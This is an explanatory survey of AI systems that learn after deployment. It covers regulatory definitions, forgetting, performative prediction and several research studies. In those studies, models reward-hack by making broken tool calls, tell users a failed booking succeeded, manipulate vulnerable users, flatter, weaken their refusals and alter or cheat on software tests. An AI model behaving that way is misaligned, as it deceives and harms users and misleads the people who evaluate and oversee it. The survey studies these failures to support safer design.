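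In the run with feedback, the median pass rate also fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth. The checklists nearly double in length between those levels, and a task that ends early counts as failed at every later level, so the drop doesn't show that agents forget.

The choice of harness made a large difference. In the run with feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with one called OpenClaw. A test of the weights alone would miss this difference, though the two harnesses may differ in much more than how they handle memory. These scores also don't measure how saved notes affect an agent's safety.

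### Models that retrain themselves

Some methods change the weights during use. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the input it has just received and then answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes this adaptation as temporary. If the operator restores the old weights afterwards, the next user gets the same model as before. Despite the weight change, such a system is closer to one that reads examples in a prompt than to one that its maker retrains. *Continual Learning Exam* explains that test-time training contributes to continual learning only when the system keeps useful changes for later.

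Zweiger and colleagues propose SEAL, a method designed to make lasting changes to a model. The model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it and trains on that list. Before this, reinforcement learning trains the model to write useful lists. The model writes several lists for the same passage, a separate copy of it trains on each, and the model learns to write lists more like the one whose copy gave the best answers.

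In the test, the model answered questions about the passages, which it could no longer see. The second column of figures is for a model trained on 200 passages together.

| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
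| The passage and its own notes, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone changed the weights but hardly affected the score, so a weight change does not prove that a system has learned. Most of the improvement came from the notes, and practice at writing them raised the score further.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on visual puzzles, using a small model that chose its own training settings. Of 40 attempts on eight puzzles, 29 (72.5%) were correct, compared with 20% before the model had practised choosing settings and none when it was only given examples in the prompt. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, so the result shows that it can learn to choose good settings, but not that it is good at such puzzles in general.

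As the model took in one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Zweiger and colleagues had done nothing specific to prevent this forgetting. Whether each update is an improvement depends on how broadly T is defined, because an update may improve answers about the latest passage and worsen answers about all the earlier ones.

### Official definitions

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs.

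The EU AI Act says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. The European Commission's guidelines give a spam filter as an example of an AI system, even though it learns from labelled emails before release and then only applies what it learned. The guidelines exclude some very simple systems, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, so a filter with only three weights might not count as AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

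The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a nearly identical definition of AI but treats adaptiveness as a matter of degree. It adds, in a separate sentence, that systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are after deployment. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, is narrower. It defines continuous learning as incremental training while a system is in operation, and describes training as a way of setting or improving a model's parameters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, distinguishes learned AI, which is static after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation.

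On a plain reading, these definitions would sort the seven cases as follows.

| System | EU and OECD: adaptive after deployment? | ISO/IEC 22989: continuous learning? | FAA: learned or learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | No | No | Learned |
| Cache | No, and probably not AI | No | Neither |
| Model its maker retrains monthly | Probably not, since each version is fixed | Doubtful, especially if training starts afresh | Learned, one version at a time |
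| Model updated from live feedback | Yes | Yes | Learning |
| Language model with examples in its prompt | Depends on what counts as the input | No | Learned |
| Agent with saved notes or skills | Yes | Probably not, if the weights are fixed | Unclear |
| Model that changes its own weights in use | Yes, if the changes last | Yes, if training continues in operation | Learning |

The cache is excluded because, under the Commission's guidelines, a system may fall outside the definition if its automatic adjustments only improve its computing performance. For examples in a prompt, the result of the EU test depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole conversation, a model given twenty examples has received a different input, so a different answer is no sign of adaptiveness. If the input is only the latest message, the system has adapted, because the same message now gets a different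 answer.

Agents with saved notes are the hardest case because the definitions are likely to classify this common kind of product differently. An agent could count as adaptive under EU law without doing continuous learning in the ISO sense. If a buyer asks whether such an agent "learns in operation", the supplier could truthfully say no, even if the agent behaves quite differently after a month of use. The buyer would learn more by asking what the agent stores and who can edit or erase it.

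None of these official definitions requires performance to improve. A delivery robot that gets worse with every update isn't learning by Mitchell's definition, but it is still adaptive in the EU's sense and learning AI in the FAA's. Leaving out that requirement is sensible for a regulator, since declines in performance are at least as important to catch as improvements. But it means that "adaptive" on a product's paperwork is no evidence that the product improves with use.

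## When the score improves and the outcome gets worse

A system that improves with use improves on its performance measure P, which usually stands in for something else. For example, a chatbot's users want good advice, which its operator cannot count, so the operator may count clicks on a thumbs-up button instead. Before release, developers can pay experts to grade answers. Afterwards, the cheapest measures come from what people do anyway, such as the clicks, completed rides and accepted suggestions that Behdin and colleagues want systems to learn from. These measures tend to rise when the service improves, but they can also rise for other reasons, and training reinforces whatever raises them.

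Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. When training Cursor's coding model Composer, for example, Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which the model incorrectly called a tool, such as the command that opens a file. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted against it.

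In an invented example, a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, so its average reward is 0.6. If it then makes broken calls on 15 of the 20 tasks it would have failed, 85 examples remain, and the average rises to (80 − 5) / 85, or 0.88. If P is the average recorded reward, the model has learned by Mitchell's definition, even though it completes no more tasks than before.

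### ChatGPT in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

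OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report testing the same update without the new signal, so people outside the company cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

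Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get the same kind of reaction. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial, so a good trial result adds little evidence beyond a good training result.

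By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The ChatGPT update was a new version with fixed weights, so the model was not learning live from its users that weekend, and OpenAI could go back to the old version. Even without live learning, a product can come to serve its users' interests less well if its maker trains the next version on their reactions.

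### Training on approval

Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small open model that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, and repeated the process.

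In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error usually brought a bad rating, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit they were tempted to resume. They liked being encouraged to resume it, so the model learned to encourage them.

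Users are unlikely to all reward such a therapist, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Those users rated encouragement highest and the rest rated good advice highest, so a policy that told the two groups apart scored higher than one that treated them alike.

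Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of those conversations, and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance. The model trained on 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The countermeasures did not work well. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying in the booking task but talked users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

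These were small models from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used less loaded tasks. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and learned from the reactions of simulated customers, voters and readers. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages that another model judged to have each fault, before and after one type of training.

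| Fault | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most by less than two percentage points. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It is also unclear whether the dishonesty won over the audience. Qwen made more misleading claims after training, but its sales pitches beat the original model's only about half a percentage point more often than chance. A safer conclusion is that rewarding persuasion did nothing to keep the models honest, and that they usually became slightly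 less honest.

Meta has tried this kind of training with real users. People who chat with its assistant can add a heart to a message, and do so for about one in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

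| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so messages containing a goodbye had received hearts twice as often as the average message. Training therefore rewarded the model for saying goodbye, although a goodbye was only a sign of a good conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score is also a stand-in, because it is another model's estimate of what experts would prefer.

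Most users would notice that goodbyes are a nuisance, but they may sincerely prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. For some of them, the researchers had set the chatbot to affirm whatever the user had done. These people came away about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

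In the 2026 version, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their three experiments, with 2,405 participants, measured intentions, so they don't show whether anyone apologised less in the end. But they are good evidence that people rating answers straight after a conversation can give the higher rating to the one that does more harm.

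*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for ones in which Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs or taking over the user's moral judgments and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average, however, when users had visibly acted on Claude's words or judgments, often with regret. Users can't mark a system down for harm they don't notice, and when they had apparently adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average.

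Each type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a better answer.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Training on approval can go wrong even if people's habits stay the same. In a feedback loop, the system's outputs also change the data it learns from next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, and the defaults then appear to confirm the prediction.

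A simple case shows what retraining does in such a loop. Suppose a hospital's software predicts how many minutes a robot will take to deliver supplies. When staff expect a long wait, they start another job, and the robot stands at the door until someone is free to unload it. Deliveries therefore take, on average,

10 + εθ minutes

where θ is the prediction and ε is the strength of its effect on the outcome. Each retraining sets θ to the latest average.

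| | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |

Retraining stops changing the prediction when θ = 10 + εθ, which means θ = 10 / (1 − ε). With ε at 0.5 this is 20, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. With ε at 1.2, the only solution is −50 minutes, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it. (In a real hospital, somebody would presumably go and find the robot.)

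Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

In the general version, ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss is the penalty for errors, and γ is its minimum curvature, so a high γ means the penalty rises steeply on either side of the best parameters. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. For the squared error in the delivery example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Starting from zero, the delivery software gets within 0.1 minutes of its stable point after 8 retrainings if ε is 0.5, but only after 66 if ε is 0.9.

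*Performative Prediction* also contains a case with no stable point. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver avoided the road with the worse forecast.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails, and large neural networks generally don't meet the one about curvature. The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever somebody releases it, so it doesn't cover lasting damage, such as the hospital staff in the policy regret example never using the robot again.

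Retraining can converge on a bad result. The delivery software's stable prediction is 20 minutes, which is right on average, so more retraining would not change it. A prediction of zero would be wrong by 10 minutes every time, but the supplies would arrive in 10 minutes instead of 20.

A stable point can also be bad by the system's own measure. Suppose the bank lends to everyone and bases its interest rate on the predicted chance of default, q, and that this makes the real chance of default 0.5 + 0.8(q − 0.5). This adapts a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues.

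| Predicted chance of default | Real chance of default | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 82% | 76% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |

A bank that starts by predicting a 100% default rate sees 90% of borrowers default, so it retrains to predict 90%. The actual rate then falls to 82%, and the cycle repeats until the predicted and actual rates settle at 50%. Each new model is the best fit to the latest loans but has a larger error in use than the model before it, and the error is largest at the stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even when the stable point is unique and retraining reliably converges to it. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and best models are close if predictions have only a weak effect on outcomes, so the danger is greatest for systems with a lot of influence.

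The table also shows that the error is a poor measure of how borrowers fare. Predicting that everyone will default and predicting that nobody will both give an error of 0.10, but the default rate is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Retraining helps borrowers if the bank starts by predicting that everyone will default and hurts them if it starts by predicting that nobody will, yet the error rises by the same amount in both cases.

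### Tay

Some of the people who supply a system's experience E may want it to go wrong. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that people could talk to on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. CNN (2016) reported that the bot learned new language and new ways to respond from these conversations. In less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft took it offline and called the incident a "coordinated attack".

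Some of this was not learning. Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me", which requires no lasting change in the system. Other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks, and an outsider can't tell how much of its language came from what it had picked up earlier. Still, Microsoft had let strangers choose Tay's experience, and some of them wanted it to become something very different from what Microsoft intended. The launch would probably have looked like a success if judged by the number of replies.

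Valiant's guarantee does not cover such cases, because people who try to corrupt a system choose examples for their effect on it. The risk extends beyond chatbots that learn live. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how ordinary users might change a model for everyone just by rating its answers. Ratings can also mislead without any attack. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

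### Would a better measure solve the problem?

One reply is that P was badly chosen in all these cases, and that developers should choose a better one. Jackson and colleagues make a version of this argument. If the reward "truly captures what users want", they write, then a higher reward means a better model by definition. They also think real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and they treat each reward hack as a bug report. For example, after they began counting broken tool calls as failures, Composer could no longer improve its reward by making them.

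This works well for faults that somebody can see and everybody agrees are faults. A broken tool call leaves a record, and a programmer whose code doesn't run will complain. It works less well when the people giving feedback are mistaken or can't see what went wrong. Correcting how OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings would not have helped with users who sincerely liked being flattered.

OpenAI responded by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch some failures, such as a false booking that the traveller discovers at the airport. But Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to predict from a product's answers whether users will stay than whether they will give a heart. Rewarding retention may also encourage flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Measures of user satisfaction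 also leave out people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as the other person in a quarrel that a user seeks advice about.

Developers can also combine several measures, but in a simple sum, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, a rise of 2.4 points in the hearts score outweighs a fall of one point in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would probably stop the endless goodbyes, but it can't prevent a fault that the helpfulness score also misses. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers that took over a user's judgment.

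Another option is to keep the imperfect measure but give it less weight. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 gained a third as many extra hearts as the version with a weight of 0.3 and lost a quarter as much helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. How much weight is safe depends on the measure, and Meta found out by trying several values.

Noticing when the pressure is too high still requires evidence from outside the measure. A test is most useful for this if developers have not trained on it, and it becomes less useful each time they use its scores to choose a version. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers provided this kind of check, but the company overruled them because the users' ratings were good.

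## Changes in behaviour outside the measured task

A performance measure covers only one task, even if it captures exactly what people want from that task. Learning the task changes weights, notes and tools that the system also uses for other things, so the system can learn by Mitchell's definition while losing an older skill or becoming less careful.

### Forgetting in a filter with two weights

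Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through learning something else. A mail filter with two features can show this. Let f₁ be a misleading link and f₂ a greeting that uses the recipient's name. The weights are 1 and 0, so the score depends only on the link. A junk message with a link and no greeting, written (1, 0), has a target of 1 and scores 1. The recipient then moves a shop's newsletter out of the junk folder. The newsletter has both features, (1, 1), so it also scores 1, but its target is 0.

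The filter now trains on the newsletter with the usual correction rule and c at 0.1. The first step lowers each weight by 0.1, which reduces the newsletter's score to 0.8. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining score, and the weights approach 0.5 and −0.5, where the newsletter scores 0. Meanwhile, the junk message's score has fallen from 1 to about 0.5, the cut-off for the junk folder.

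Weights of 1 and −1 would have scored both messages correctly. Training did not reach them because the filter trained only on the newsletter, so every correction was a multiple of the newsletter's features, (1, 1). Each correction therefore changed both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stayed at 1.

Replay avoids this by mixing stored old examples into the new training. Suppose the filter alternates between the newsletter and the junk message, training on each until its score is right. After each round of training on the newsletter, the junk message scores 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the weights approach 1 and −1.

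A weight penalty needs no stored examples. It adds a cost for moving the weights away from their old values. If the cost is the same for both weights, the filter might minimise

(w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

The first term is the error on the newsletter and the other two are the penalty. The best weights are 0.67 and −0.33, which leave both messages' scores off by a third. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old task. The old junk message had no greeting, so w₂ never affected its score. With a penalty on w₁ alone, the best weights are 1 and −1. In a large network, though, the same weight usually matters to many tasks, and EWC estimates the importance of each weight separately.

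### Remedies in larger systems

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) lists five families of remedies for forgetting: replay, regularisation (which includes weight penalties), and changes to the optimisation method, to the model's internal representations and to its architecture. In *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025), replay performed slightly worse than the ideal of training on all the data together. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a weight penalty, had a lower overall error than plain retraining, but there was no statistical difference between the two in how much they forgot.

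More replay can improve performance on earlier tasks but make new ones harder to learn. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. At a replay frequency of 5%, learning later tasks lowered the robots' score on earlier ones by 21.1 points. The score fell by 8.75 points at 10% and rose by 1.5 at 20%. At 50% it rose by 8.68, but the robots had difficulty learning the new tasks.

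Somebody also has to keep the old data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) points out that manufacturers often can't, because there is too much of it or because governance rules or their systems prevent it. The paper's method, ReCL, reconstructs old examples from the network's weights and mixes them with the new data. It relies on the fact that training tends to settle on weights that separate the training examples by as wide a margin as possible, and such weights contain traces of the examples. The two-weight filter is a rough illustration. Its weights changed by −0.5 × (1, 1), which shows that the newsletter had both features.

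Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on public image collections and industrial data, then on predictive maintenance at Bosch, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process. They report large gains in every experiment, though the method only slows forgetting. The method also suggests that a network may retain some information from its training records after those records are deleted.

Forgetting is hard to measure because an average can stay level while many individual results change. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's route through traffic, an update changed the outcome in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was meant to improve, but the net success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. If 270 of 1,000 outcomes change and the net loss is 10, for example, the car now fails in 140 scenarios it used to handle and succeeds in 130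 it used to fail.

The measured change also depends on the starting point. The standard measure compares a system's final score on a task with its score just after learning that task. By this measure, the planners' score in simulated driving fell by 0.007, which is too little to detect. The drop from the original model's score was much larger, at 0.135, because nearly all the damage occurred while the planners were learning the task. An operator who used only the standard measure would conclude that the updates had done no harm.

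Stored cases can also help here by showing which old successes an update has undone. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a business agent that went through four rounds of revision, each based on 210 cases from 15 days of use. Its success rate on past cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without a record of cases resolved in earlier rounds, but stayed near 84% with one. The agent did about as well on new cases either way.

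### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it in *Nature* in 2024. In one of their tests, a network had to learn thousands of tasks in succession, each time telling two kinds of picture apart. Standard networks did well at first, but by the 2,000th task they could be no better than a much simpler linear model.

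One cause is visible in a single unit of a network. Many units add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If a unit has one input, always between 0 and 1, and its weight drifts to −2, its output is always zero. A small change to the weight would leave the output at zero, so training does not change it and the unit stays useless. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units to random values.

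Retraining from scratch solves this problem because it starts with fresh weights. Replay doesn't, since a dead unit can't learn from old examples either. This is a practical reason to replace a deployed model now and then, even if it has been adapting well.

### Four ways an agent can change itself

Forgetting usually means losing a skill, but a system can also become less cautious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order and combination of steps they use). They call it "misevolution" when this self-improvement causes unintended harm.

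Researchers studied changes in weights using models that had trained on coding tasks the models set for themselves. All the models did worse on safety tests after this training, although the data they had generated contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and tested a model every ten steps, its results worsened gradually. Another agent, which operated a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on such sites.

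In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down general strategies from them. Its weights stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any strategies, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the attempts that replaced refusals failed. This comparison can't show whether the agent had learned to value finishing the job over refusing, or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect.

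An agent can also learn a shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In one medical case, where reassurance had earned good feedback, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. This is a form of reward hacking that happens without training. Across seven leading models, an average of 71.8% of responses were against the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the models had no memory. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage the shortcut, so the rate does not estimate how often this happens in real products.

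A longer simulation showed that such a change can be sudden. A customer-service agent dealt with 100 simulated users, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed queries after every ten users. It behaved steadily until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was behaving much less safely, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. A monthly average of its past behaviour would not have predicted the change.

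To test tool-making, the researchers gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then receive an archive whose file names would make the tool overwrite a system file. The eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and others from using a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

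Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. Of the six models tested, the most cautious refused 7.3% of the time.

The change in workflow looked the most innocent. An automatic search for better ways to solve programming problems settled on making three attempts and selecting one. Refusals of harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Simple arithmetic could explain most of this. If each attempt had a 0.363 chance of being a refusal and the selection step preferred any answer to a refusal, then the chance of a final refusal would be

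0.363³ = 0.048

or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the close match is partly luck. But Shao and colleagues did find that the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, including more harmful ones.

They also tried remedies. After the change in weights, they gave the model further safety training. For the other three changes, they added a sentence or two to the instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

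| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools found online | Malicious projects refused | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instruction about memories restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals. The one about online tools helped far more, but the agent still accepted three in ten malicious projects, which makes it unsafe to run unsupervised. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend an automatic security scan and a second check each time a tool is reused, but they did not test these measures.

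### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent that makes more mistakes as its memory grows may just be getting harder tasks. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email assistant process 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, written between January 2000 and August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Unsafe responses accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for a version without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

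To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers built up an agent's memory from the first 200 tasks in a stream, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage they tested the agent on the same 40 harmless requests, without letting it save anything from the tests. They also tested a copy with no memory on each request. They attributed an unsafe response to memory only if the copy had responded safely and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had stored.

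The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on simulated work at a medical practice and a university registrar's office. Designs that searched widely through old material became less safe as that material built up, with failure rates of roughly 30–50% in the simulated offices. A design that kept mainly recent material stayed at around 10–20%. The upward trend mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of past tasks, so what the agents had stored mattered more than the order in which they had encountered it.

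In a typical failure, an assistant answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records. Summaries cause less obvious failures. One assistant had processed two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It stored the two amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which appeared in neither email.

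Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that keep plain text files and have access to a user's computer. The agents had 20 jobs, such as running a health check on a service, with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated work in memory. The researchers planted recognisable passwords in the system so they could tell for certain when an agent exposed one. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as memory grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 10% on one platform and 30% on another, a difference of four jobs out of 20.

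These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect. For the office tests, Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a trial run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

They also built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved before the agent replies. It caught 97% of the failures in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office, but its combined scores for accuracy and coverage imply that only about half of its warnings were correct in the first setting and about two in five in the second. An operator could have the agent answer without its memory whenever the monitor gives a warning, but the agent would then go without useful memories as well as harmful ones.

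### Lessons applied too widely

Agents sometimes remember something true but apply it in the wrong situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do harmless tasks and write their own notes about them. The researchers then started a new session with those notes loaded and gave the agents a different kind of task, on which the right behaviour did not depend on memory.

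In their formal description, H is the agent's history, m is its note, and sc(H) and sc(m) are the situations that each one covers. A note is too broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). For example, suppose that 95% of an agent's jobs are file clean-ups, where it can safely act without asking, and 5% are payments, where it can't. The note "during clean-ups, act without asking" causes no harm if the agent follows it exactly. With the shorter note "act without asking", the agent mishandles every payment, which is 5% of its jobs. An agent can also apply a carefully worded note too widely, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

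The table shows some of the largest effects, along with one model that barely changed. All the models are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Harmless experience | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With its notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user told it to stop asking for confirmation of small coding chores | Taking risky coding actions without asking | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 81% |
| A user wanted kindness after a painful event | Preferring the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
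| Uncritical feedback had harmed a user | Finding flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| It updated software tests that were out of date | Altering a correct test so that it missed a security or other safeguard failure | Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| The same test updates | Cheating on coding tasks that it could not honestly pass | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| The same test updates | The same cheating | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

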